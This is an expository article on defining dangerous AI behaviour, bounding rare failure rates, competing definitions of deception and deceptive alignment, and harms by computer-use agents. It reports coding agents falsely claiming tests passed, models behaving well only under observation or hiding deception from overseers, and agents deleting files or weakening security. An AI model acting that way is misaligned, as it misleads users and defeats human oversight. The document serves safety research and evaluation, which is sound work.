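# Defining Dangerous AI Behaviour and Bounding How Often It Occurs

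## Dangerous behaviour as a threshold, and why rare failures need a bound

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of the field's work concerns language models and agents. A language model is a program that takes in text (a prompt) and produces text in reply, and an agent is a language model with tools for running commands, sending messages or editing files. Anyone claiming that such a system is safe enough needs to define dangerous behaviour and give evidence that it is rare. The definition needs a cut-off between a harmless slip and a dangerous act, which ordinary language does not provide. Developers test these systems before release, but ordinary testing gives very little information about failures that happen once in a million uses.

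### From a requirement to an event

A definition can start from a *safety desideratum*, a stated property that the system should have, such as honesty or staying open to human correction. Take an assistant that tidies a user's computer, with the requirement that it must not delete files without permission. Nobody can count violations of that sentence yet. Does permission to "clear out the old stuff" cover last year's tax folder? What about a temporary file that the assistant itself made a minute ago? The developer needs a *measure*, a rule that gives each session a number for how far the behaviour departs from the desideratum. The number of files deleted without permission would do, and so would the hours of work needed to recreate them. The developer then picks a *violation threshold*, the value of the measure above which the behaviour counts as dangerous. If $y$ is what the assistant did,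 $r(y)$ the measure and $\tau$ the threshold, the dangerous event is

$$r(y) > \tau.$$

In any session this event either happens or does not, so it can have a probability.

Suppose the measure is the number of files deleted and the threshold is zero. Deleting one cached thumbnail is then dangerous behaviour. If the assistant does that in one session in twenty, a million sessions produce 50,000 reports, and the session in which it deleted somebody's 40-file thesis is somewhere among them. A developer who trains the assistant until the reports stop may end up with one that asks permission for everything. A threshold of 1,000 files would exclude the thumbnails, but it would also exclude the thesis. Part of the problem is the measure, since a file count treats a thumbnail and a chapter alike. Hours of lost work would distinguish them but are harder to compute. People have to choose the threshold,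 because the desideratum does not specify one.

Published work uses scores and thresholds to identify dangerous behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores replies from 1 to 10 for deception, a form of dishonesty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated judge that gives each reply one of five scores between 0 and 1, and counts 0.75 or more as harmful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes a "yellow line" at 0.4 on a safety score for dishonesty, and all the models in its evaluation were on the safe side. But the proposal draws on that evaluation, so the models' passing is weak evidence that the line is in the right place.

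The exact threshold matters more for some behaviours than for others. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studied replies that run on far too long, measuring length in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. For one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, about one test prompt in ten drew a reply of at least 479 tokens, one in a hundred drew at least 992, and about 0.39% reached the paper's threshold of 20,000. Roughly doubling the threshold from 479 tokens therefore cuts the probability tenfold, while a further twentyfold increase cuts it by less than a factor of three. A threshold is easier to defend in that upper range, where nearby values define nearly the same event.

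A person or program must also apply the threshold to each output. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, calls such a program a catastrophe detector. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge that flags borderline replies will raise the measured failure rate even if the model has not changed.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers in older fields distinguish several things that everyday speech treats as one. A US Air Force airworthiness bulletin gives the example of a design team with no evidence that its wiring stays clear of the hydraulic lines. The design fails a written criterion, which is a *non-compliance*. The lack of separation is the *hazard*, which an aircraft can have for its whole life without catching fire. The *mishap* is the uncontrolled fire that could result, and the *harm* is the injuries and the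 loss of the aircraft.

*Risk* combines how bad a mishap would be with how likely it is. Assessors using the American military standard MIL-STD-882E give each potential mishap a severity category and a probability level, then use a table to convert the pair into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low, according to a briefing from NDIA (2014), a defence-industry association. In another NDIA briefing, the standard's "improbable" level is generally less than one in a million.

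For the file assistant, the hazard is its ability to delete files without confirmation, the dangerous behaviour is a deletion over the threshold, and the harm is the lost thesis. If the user kept a backup, the dangerous behaviour still occurred, but the thesis was not lost. Tests of AI systems mostly measure behaviour, so most probabilities in this field are probabilities of behaviour. Estimating the probability of harm requires a further argument about what happens after the behaviour.

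Engineers also separate required behaviour from deviation. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1. Defining required behaviour*, guidance for robots and other autonomous systems, begins by specifying what counts as sufficiently safe behaviour. The University of York's *3. Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* then covers how the system might depart from that specification in operation. These failures can be random, such as a component degrading, or systematic, such as a design error. The parameters of a trained language model do not wear out, so nearly all of its own failures are systematic, and the same input with the same random draws produces the same failure again. Chance comes from which inputs arrive and from the random draws most models use to pick each word.

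A system can also be dangerous while it does what its specification requires. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* tells engineers to look for hazards in nominal behaviour as well as deviant behaviour, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Misbehaviours* avoids the word "fault" partly for this reason. For example, an assistant with permission to remove duplicates may follow its specification and still remove the copy that another program needed. A definition that starts from a list of desiderata covers only departures from those desiderata, so if the list omits one, changing the threshold will not fix the omission.

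### Average case, worst case and the input distribution

Developers typically train machine-learning systems to do well on average. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this can leave tail events, rare outcomes that might cause significant harm, without meaningful control. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about language models. For example, if an ordinary reply has a training loss of 1, and a catastrophic reply has a loss of 1,000 but occurs once in a million replies, the catastrophic replies add only 0.001, or 0.1%, to the average loss. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to avoid them.

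*Worst-case* performance is how a system behaves on the input where it does worst. *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that safety arguments about average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. It gives medicine and law as examples of uses where one error could do substantial harm. Checking every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{200}$ possible prompts of 40 tokens. Estimating the total probability of the inputs that lead to harmful behaviour is more tractable. *Tail risk* is the probability of a harmful event too rare to appear in ordinary testing.

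That probability depends on the *input distribution*, the stated probabilities with which the model receives each possible input. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by drawing random numbers and converting them into tokens through the vocabulary of a "surrogate" language model. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts but not the model under test. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability of a reply of 20,000 tokens or more was 0.545 with the model as its own surrogate and 0.0093 with a small Qwen model as the surrogate, a nearly sixtyfold difference. Neither figure is the model's real failure rate, because each applies only to its own input distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often people will meet the behaviour in use.

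### Probabilities over inputs, over answers and over models

Write $D(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ arrives, and $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model answers it with $y$. The overall rate of dangerous behaviour is

$$p = \sum_x D(x) \sum_{y:\, r(y) > \tau} P(y \mid x).$$

The outer sum runs over inputs, and the inner sum runs over possible answers to a single input. Researchers often study one and hold the other fixed.

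Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolate the *probability over inputs*. They make the model deterministic, so that it always picks its top-scoring next token, and ask what share of inputs leads to the event. They study cases where this share is too small for random sampling to find, a problem they call low probability estimation. Angell and colleagues isolate the *probability over repeated answers* by fixing one query and asking how often the model's randomly drawn answers to it are harmful.

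An overall rate of one disaster in 10,000 requests could mean that every request carries a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, or that one request in 10,000 leads to disaster every time. In the second case, a developer who finds that request can block it. A test that gives the model each prompt only once cannot distinguish the two cases. Kaur gives a real example of this confusion from the documentation of Anthropic's model Claude 2. Testers drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, however, and the rate per response cannot be calculated because the document does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

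The *probability over models* concerns training, which starts from random numbers and usually takes its data in random order, so running the same procedure again gives a somewhat different model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous model, meaning one whose use, behind a safety filter, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold that people have set. A bound of one in a thousand means that the developer has at most a one in a thousand chance of ending up with a dangerous model, not that one answer in a thousand is bad. If that happens, the excess risk lasts as long as the model is in use. More tests of the finished model do not sample from this distribution, because each training run produces only one draw from it.

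### The rule of three

An *estimate* is a best guess at a probability. A *bound* is a value that the probability does not exceed, under stated assumptions and at a stated confidence, so it can be correct even if it is well above the true probability. After $n$ trials with no failures, the obvious estimate is $0/n$, or zero, which is unsafe to rely on for a system that will face a billion requests. Parulekar and Liu note that an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, while an overestimate raises false alarms or sends auditors to the wrong place.

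The bound for a clean test takes three lines to derive. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound, find the $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean run would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, which would require prior probabilities for the possible rates.

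If a system completes 65,536 trials without a failure, a large test by the standards of public safety benchmarks, the bound on its failure rate is $3/65{,}536$, or about 4.6 in 100,000. At that rate, it would fail about 46,000 times in a billion uses, and according to Angell and colleagues, language models receive billions of queries every day. AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts, so a clean run on it bounds the rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174. A tester would need three million clean trials to bound the rate at one in a million, the military standard's "improbable" level.

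Kaur also calculates how often a flawed system would pass. The table gives the percentage chance that a system with a given true failure rate shows no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

A benchmark run with no failures is good evidence against common failures but little evidence against rare ones. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses passes a 520-prompt test 95% of the time. Testers can use larger tests, which are expensive, or tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, that result is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure,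 when the question is whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that. The percentages are illustrative, and a tester would have to measure the 90% on a model already known to be unsafe.

The rule also holds only if the trials are independent, and trials on benchmark prompts often are not, because prompt writers produce many variants from one template. The usual correction divides $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 65,536 trials are then equivalent to about 19,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to around 16 in 100,000. This correction is approximate, and Kaur prefers to model the dependence directly.

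### Distribution shift

Even with perfect independence, the bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and those it receives in use. Suppose the file assistant misbehaves only when a folder named "temp" holds live business records. On the test computers, this might happen once in 100,000 sessions. If a company whose accounting software keeps its records in "temp" then installs the assistant on every machine, the situation that was rare in testing is normal there, even though the assistant has not changed.

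Kaur describes the general case, in which harmful inputs almost never appear in testing but make up almost all inputs in deployment. The system passes the test and then fails nearly every time in use, so a clean test alone places no upper limit on failures in deployment. Setting a limit requires an assumption that links the two, such as that no input is more than $k$ times as likely in deployment as in testing. The failure rate can then grow at most $k$-fold, so with $k = 1{,}000$, the bound of 4.6 in 100,000 becomes 4.6%. Whether any such $k$ holds for a real product is an empirical question, and the available evidence is not reassuring. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may be closer to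 what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

Attackers also shift the distribution of inputs, since they search for inputs that a random test would almost never draw. The model's own behaviour could be another source of shift. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* describes an AI system that intends to subvert human supervision and acts harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. Random tests would seldom include such a case, but the system would cause harm whenever one arose in use. Wu and Hilton care about probabilities that look negligible on the test distribution because a shift in the inputs can make the same behaviour much more likely.

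## Defining deception as a violation of honesty

Violations of honesty are harder to count than deleted files, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a habit, and most definitions of deception depend on which it is.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and run the project's 212 tests. Two tests fail. The agent reports "All tests pass", and the user ships the code. The report could have come about in several ways:

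- The *lying agent* read the two failures and reported success so that the user would close the task.
- The *misreading agent* used a command that cut the log short, saw "210 passed" and took it for a clean run.
- The *rewarded agent* came out of a training process that gave higher scores to reports announcing success. It now ends its reports that way whatever the log contains.

False reports are common in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 21 had misreported the outcome of a check. In one case, an agent filtered the output of Biome, a code checker, down to a line reporting 236 files checked and no fixes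 applied. The agent announced "All clean", but Biome can print that line even when it finds errors, and a later run found an error.

### Strategic deception and deceptive alignment

Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines *strategic deception* as an attempt to "systematically cause a false belief in another entity" to achieve some outcome. The attempt counts even if it fails, so an agent that lies to a user who already knows the truth from reading the log still qualifies. "Systematically" means the behaviour is targeted at a goal, which excludes a pathological liar who tells many people unconnected lies.

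The lying agent meets this definition, but the misreading agent does not. The rewarded agent is closest to Apollo's example of a language model that flatters users because of patterns in its training data. Apollo would not call that model strategically deceptive without evidence that it flatters people to further some goal. An observer therefore has to know what the agent was trying to achieve to apply the definition.

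Apollo uses the narrower term *deceptive alignment* for an AI that has goals its designers did not intend and pursues them through strategic deception. Such an AI behaves well when it expects oversight and otherwise follows its own goals. To identify it, an observer has to know the designers' intentions as well as the agent's goals. If the company had secretly told the agent to report success to keep customers happy, the agent would be strategically deceiving its users but would not be deceptively aligned, because its designers wanted the lie.

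The rewarded agent is again hard to classify. Apollo counts a model as deceptive if its final goal is to seem aligned. The agent could qualify on the same grounds if training gave it the goal of looking successful, but it does not if training taught it only a stock phrase.

### Belief and intention

Ward and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 that also covers what the deceived person believes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates it as three conditions, which for the test report come to this:

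- The agent intentionally causes the user's decision.
- The user believes that the tests passed, and they did not.
- The agent does not believe that they passed.

The misreading agent fails the last condition. The lying agent meets all the conditions if the user believes the report. If the user has read the log, they form no false belief and so are not deceived, although Apollo would count the attempt. The rewarded agent would meet the last condition even if it had no belief about the tests, because the condition requires only that it "does not believe" the claim, not that it "believes the opposite". Whether it deceived the user then depends on whether it intended to influence them. Apollo left out the last condition, partly because a person may still be deceiving someone when they make a claim they think is probably, but not certainly, false.

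*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats this definition as functional, so accepting a claim means acting as though it were true. That works well for the user, who either ships the code or does not, but less well for the agent. If the agent reported success and then went back to repair one of the failing tests, that would be good evidence of what it believed, whereas an agent that stops after its report leaves no such evidence.

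*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, counts behaviour as deceptive if it produces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that suit the system's objectives, regardless of the system's mental states. This makes the rewarded agent easy to classify, but it may also count the misreading agent as deceptive, because its mistake got its task approved.

### Deception and confusion

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, separates deceptive alignment from *goal drift*, also called confusion, in which the agent's goal has moved away from the one people intended. The separation uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $X$ reveals about $Y$. Let $G$ be the intended goal, $A$ the agent's actual goal and $B$ its behaviour, and let $O$ be 1 when someone is observing the agent and 0 otherwise. With $H(G)$ for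 the total uncertainty about $G$, goal drift implies

$$I(G;A) \ll H(G),$$

so the agent's goal reveals little about the intended one. Deceptive alignment implies

$$I(A;B \mid O=1) \ll I(A;B \mid O=0),$$

so the agent's behaviour reveals much less about its goal under observation.

For example, suppose half the agents in a group want to report accurately and half want approval, so learning an agent's goal yields one bit. Every agent sees a log with two failures. The approval-seekers claim success when nobody else will read the log, and admit the failures when somebody will. Without observation, a report reveals the agent's goal, so the mutual information between the two is one bit. Under observation, all the reports are the same, so the mutual information is zero. These approval-seekers are deceptively aligned. If they instead claimed success in both situations, the mutual information would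 be one bit each time, and they would count as confused under Young's formulas.

The lying agent therefore counts as deceptive only if it lies less under observation. An agent that always lies to everyone shows goal drift. The misreading agent shows neither deception nor goal drift, because it has the right goal but is wrong about a fact. The rewarded agent shows goal drift if approval has become its goal. But Young allows a second reading, in which a model understands what people want and still produces what the grader rewards because it is being graded.

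These quantities are hard to measure. People can see a model's behaviour only while they are observing it, and under observation the two failures can look identical. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states that behaviour can single out one hypothesis about a model only if no other hypothesis predicts the same observations. Young also concedes that nobody can read a language model's goals directly. The formulas also require a range of possible goals. For a single agent with one known, fixed goal, $A$ has no uncertainty, so every mutual information involving it is zero.

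The table compares the verdicts on the false test report.

| Definition | Lied | Misread the log | Rewarded for such reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim not supported by the records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strategic deception | Yes | No | If it pursues a goal |
| Deceptive alignment, Apollo's version | If its goal is one the designers did not intend | No | If looking successful has become its goal |
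| Belief and intention | If the user believes it | No | If it intends to influence the user |
| Deceptive alignment, Young's version | If it lies less under observation | No | Usually goal drift |

### What an observer could find out

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because every label depends on claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They distinguish *conditioned* deception, which is a learned or instinctive response, from *tactical* deception, which an agent chooses because of its effect on someone's mind. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests conditioning.

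The same kind of experiment would help explain the test report. A researcher could tell the agent that another program will send the user the full log. An agent that lies to influence what the user believes would then have a reason to stop, whereas one acting from a trained habit would probably continue. An agent that misread the log should correct its report when shown the complete log. These experiments show what an agent tends to do, so they are only indirect evidence about why it wrote one particular report.

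*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why an output alone is not enough to establish deception. Suppose a machine flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, but nothing in the machine picked the false report because it would mislead anyone. Random word choice can mislead in the same way. If the true result is "failed", a model that gives "failed" a 90% chance and "passed" a 10% chance will make a false report one time in ten, even though it favours the truth.

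Shkolnikov therefore looks at the model's scores for the possible answers before the random draw, to see whether the model favours falsehoods that benefit it. For the coding agent, a researcher could compare how often it reports success on failing tests with how often it reports failure on passing ones. If nearly all the errors are false successes, carelessness is a less likely explanation. But the rewarded agent would produce the same pattern, and so would a log viewer that tends to cut off failures. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the supposed mechanism. Other interventions gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer, so an observer can sometimes establish more than the fact that a statement was false.

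Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an agent writes "two tests failed, but I will say they passed", that is enough for most purposes to label its claim deceptive, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. They also warn that written reasoning is not always faithful, and that a detector tested only on cases where the model admits to deceiving may have learned to detect the admission rather than the deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution with the word "deception" when researchers cannot show that the model's own beliefs were accurate.

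Role-play and instructions also make it hard to judge whether a model is being dishonest. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which it was a secret service agent hiding a breach from the president. Gemini denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. They also found that telling Gemini it was Qwen, a different company's model, seemed to change what it believed about itself. If it did, Gemini's claim to be Qwen was arguably honest.

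### Counting misstatements

A developer can avoid most of these questions by giving the model the facts and counting its reports that contradict them. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,532 tasks. Each task has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or a conflict between goals. The deception rate is the share of runs that a judge model labels deceptive.

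Their definition refers to goal-directed behaviour, but in practice the label depends on whether the agent misrepresented the information it was given. The method assumes that the agent understood that information, so an agent that misread a complete log could count as deceptive, while one that saw only a shortened log probably would not.

The rates depend heavily on the inputs. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 was deceptive in 3.09% of neutral runs and 99.64% of induced ones. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 53.12% to 78.59%, so inducement reversed the two models' ranking on honesty. These figures estimate deception only on the benchmark's own tasks. The judge agreed with human volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100 cases, which is accurate enough to measure rates like these but not a rate of one in a million, because the judge's errors would far outnumber the real cases.

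Yang and colleagues need even less information about the agent, because they compare each claim with the records and don't consider intent. Their automated detector found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

The developer loses the distinction between error and deceit. A user with broken code may not care about it, but it affects the remedy, since a better log viewer would help an agent that misreads logs but not one that lies. It also affects how far test results apply to real use, because a lying agent may lie only on tasks where nobody will check.

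### Checking for a property that rules deception out

Developers could instead look for a different property that is easier to check and that no deceptive model could have. AI safety researchers call this an *acceptability predicate*, a yes-or-no condition on the whole model. When the idea was proposed around 2020, the main candidate was *myopia*, which roughly means optimizing only the present answer and not its consequences. A myopic model has no incentive to mislead people for a later gain. Developers would check for the property throughout training, using tools that examine the model's internal workings, so that training never produced a deceptive model.

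Write $S(M)$ if model $M$ is free of the catastrophic behaviour in question, here deception, $A(M)$ if it has the chosen property, and $O(M)$ if the overseer judges that it has the property. The overseer is whoever or whatever does the checking. A good predicate should meet six conditions:

1. *Acceptability:* $A(M) \Rightarrow S(M)$. Every model with the property is safe in this sense.
2. *Oversight:* $S(M) \land O(M) \Rightarrow A(M)$. If a safe model passes the check, it really has the property. Deceptive models may still fool the overseer.
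3. *Buffer:* no single training step takes a model from the approved region to the unsafe one. It has to pass through a zone of safe models that the overseer rejects.
4. *Oversight gradient:* inside that zone, training always pushes the model away from the unsafe region.
5. *Performance:* the best approved model is not much worse than the best safe model.
6. *Training cost:* the checks do not make training much harder.

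Training must also begin outside the unsafe region, whatever the predicate.

The conditions do not rely on an overseer to catch deceptive models, even though some would be easy to catch. If training penalises a deceptive model for getting caught, the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to hide the deception better. The overseer would then stop detecting deception, and the model would appear to have been fixed.

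For the coding agent, the predicate could be that it works out its verdict on the tests from the log, without being influenced by its expectations about the reader. The lying agent fails. The rewarded agent also fails, because it ignores the log, and nobody has to decide whether it intended anything. The misreading agent passes, which is acceptable because ordinary training and testing can deal with honest errors. But satisfying this predicate rules out deception only about the verdict, so the agent could still lie about which tests it ran. Extending the predicate to everything the agent writes would stop it from explaining a bug differently to a beginner and an expert, which would reduce its performance.

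*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure can be sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (never failing a safe one) and reasonably fast if the guarantee must cover an unlimited range of inputs. A procedure can have any two of these properties. The result does not rule out an acceptability predicate that is sufficient for safety, checkable and reachable by training, because such a predicate is not complete. Its buffer consists of safe models that fail the check. The drawback is lower performance, and in the extreme case a check that fails every model is sound and fast but leaves no model to use.

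Agarwal illustrates the difficulty using systems that have one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. Each system outputs 1 for inputs above $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and it is safe if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. If a tester tries only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a safe system with $\theta = 0.04$ and an unsafe one with $\theta = 0.06$ give identical results, so a sound tester has to reject every safe system. But a single test at 0.05 would separate those two, and a tester who could read $\theta$ would need no tests. Acceptability checking likewise assumes that tools for examining large models can find the few quantities that matter. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees but accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted property hard to verify.

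Reaching such a model through training looks harder than writing the predicate down. A wider buffer excludes more of the good models, which makes the performance condition harder to meet. Early in training, the buffer may seem to work because clumsy deception is easy to catch. But a more capable model might hide its deception as soon as it starts deceiving, which would leave no buffer. Training against the overseer's verdict may also produce models that look acceptable under the overseer's tools without having the property.

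The results above don't prove that the six conditions conflict, but they don't provide a predicate that meets them either. The buffer and gradient conditions concern every path training might take, so tests of the finished model cannot confirm them. As stated, the scheme gives neither an estimate nor a bound. If the conditions held on most training paths, a developer could at best claim a probability over models.

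### Unintended harm by computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines *unintended behaviour* in such agents by four criteria, all of which must hold.

The behaviour must *deviate from the user's intent*, including what the user left unsaid. In the main example, a user wants a restricted account that can log in remotely over SSH, and the agent turns on password login for the whole machine. Users rarely list everything an agent must not do, so human annotators or automated judges infer the intent from the instruction.

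*The inputs must be benign.* Nobody asks for harm, and nothing on the screen tries to manipulate the agent, which leaves out attackers altogether.

The behaviour must also be *unsafe*, not just irrelevant. For cybersecurity harms, Jones and colleagues use the standard categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which cover leaked data, corrupted data and lost access. They also define a class of harms in which the agent pursues its own goals, but their experiment does not include it.

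Finally, the behaviour must be *distinct from a general mistake*. Deleting a file counts if the agent wrongly decided that the task required it, but not if the agent clicked Delete when it meant to click Save. Jones and colleagues look for this difference in the agent's written reasoning, which they call an imperfect proxy.

This last criterion again requires inferring an agent's mental state. An agent that misunderstands its instructions and deliberately acts on them can count, while one that misreads a test log does not. Jones and colleagues exclude such slips because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. That is reasonable for a research programme, but a slip can delete a user's thesis just as a deliberate act can, so a developer who wants the total rate of harmful deletions has to count slips too.

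The experiment started from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and a small rewording of the instruction that would make that harm more likely. The new wording had to resemble an ordinary request and could not ask for the harm. This gave 361 starting points, or seeds. An agent then carried out each reworded instruction, and an automated evaluator checked its actions for harm. If the evaluator found none, another model revised the wording and the agent tried again, up to ten times.

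The table shows the results when GPT-5 did the rewording. Operator is OpenAI's computer-use agent. Opus ran on a random sample of 120 seeds because of its cost.

| Agent | System tasks: seeds leading to harm (%) | Of high or critical severity (%) | Multi-application tasks: seeds leading to harm (%) | Of high or critical severity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5 | 10.1 | 60.8 | 9.3 |
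| Operator | 81.6 | 13.2 | 67.8 | 8.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0 | 15.0 | 86.7 | 15.3 |

The severity columns give shares of all seeds, including those that led to no harm.

For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks whose original wording caused no harm in five runs. A task that caused harm in one run out of ten would pass this filter 59% of the time, and ten more runs with the original wording would cause harm at least once 65% of the time. Some of the successes may therefore come from repetition rather than rewording, and running the original wording ten times would show how many.

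The evaluator also overcounts harmful cases. Human annotators confirmed 79.5% of those they checked, and agreed with 98% of the harmless verdicts in a sample of 50. On system tasks chosen for severity, Opus's rate fell from 93.3% by the automated count to 56.7% after human checks.

Even the corrected figures are neither estimates nor bounds for how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the search for each seed continued until it found a harm or ran out of attempts. The experiment shows that believable requests can lead capable agents to do serious damage, and that the problem is not limited to one model. When Jones and colleagues gave 117 human-verified instructions to seven other agents, running each three times, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once. Vague requests to clean up repeatedly led agents to delete too much.

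### How degree enters

Most of these definitions classify behaviour as either deceptive or not, but a violation threshold needs a graded measure. Apollo describes strategic deception as a spectrum, on which more consistent and better-planned deception is more strategic. To call a model deceptively aligned, Apollo also requires the deception to persist when the prompt encourages honesty, and it admits that the cut-off for this is arbitrary. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a graded measure called belief misalignment, which tracked human judgements of deception more closely than four earlier measures. Bengio and colleagues instead measure coordinated underestimates of harm.

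A false statement can be highly deceptive and do almost no damage, so a developer may also want to grade the stakes. Jones and colleagues used an evaluator that grades them for computer-use agents on six levels, from none to critical. Yang and colleagues measured how much work false reports caused after users challenged them. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.57 minutes.

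Persistence can also mean how long the false belief lasts. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent counted 14 pending tasks on a list of 10, and the wrong number went into a project file. Agents that pick up a project later rely on such records, so an error in a file can outlast the conversation that produced it.

None of these definitions counts how many people a falsehood misleads, but a developer could add that. One possible measure is

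$$r = \sum_i s_i t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the number of hours for which person $i$ believes the false report and $s_i$ is what each of those hours costs. If every hour costs one unit, a report that fools one developer for six minutes scores 0.1, and one that fools a team of 40 for three 40-hour weeks scores 4,800. A threshold of 100 would separate them. The sum treats 100 people misled for an hour each the same as one person misled for 100 hours, which not everyone will accept.

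The misreading agent can exceed this threshold as easily as the lying agent. A developer who thinks lies are worse could set a lower threshold for them, but would then need evidence of intent again. The hours a user spends holding a false belief also depend on the user, since someone who reruns the tests straight away corrects it within minutes. That makes $r$ closer to a measure of harm than of behaviour. To measure behaviour alone, the developer could score each report by the harm it would do to a user who believed it and did not check.

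## The Alignment Research Center's proposal for estimating tail risk

A developer who grades behaviour by the harm it does may care most about behaviour so harmful that even one occurrence is unacceptable. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed estimating the probability of such behaviour without first finding an input that causes it. ARC calls behaviour *catastrophic* if it must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but not catastrophic in this sense. People choose how harmful behaviour must be to count as catastrophic, so the definition has a violation threshold even though ARC doesn't state it as a number.

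### The catastrophe detector

ARC's example is an AI engineering assistant, $M$, which receives a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. It should never suggest anything that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The catastrophe detector, $C$, returns 1 if the suggested action is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The quantity to estimate is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big],$$

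the probability that the detector fires when project descriptions come from the input distribution $D$.

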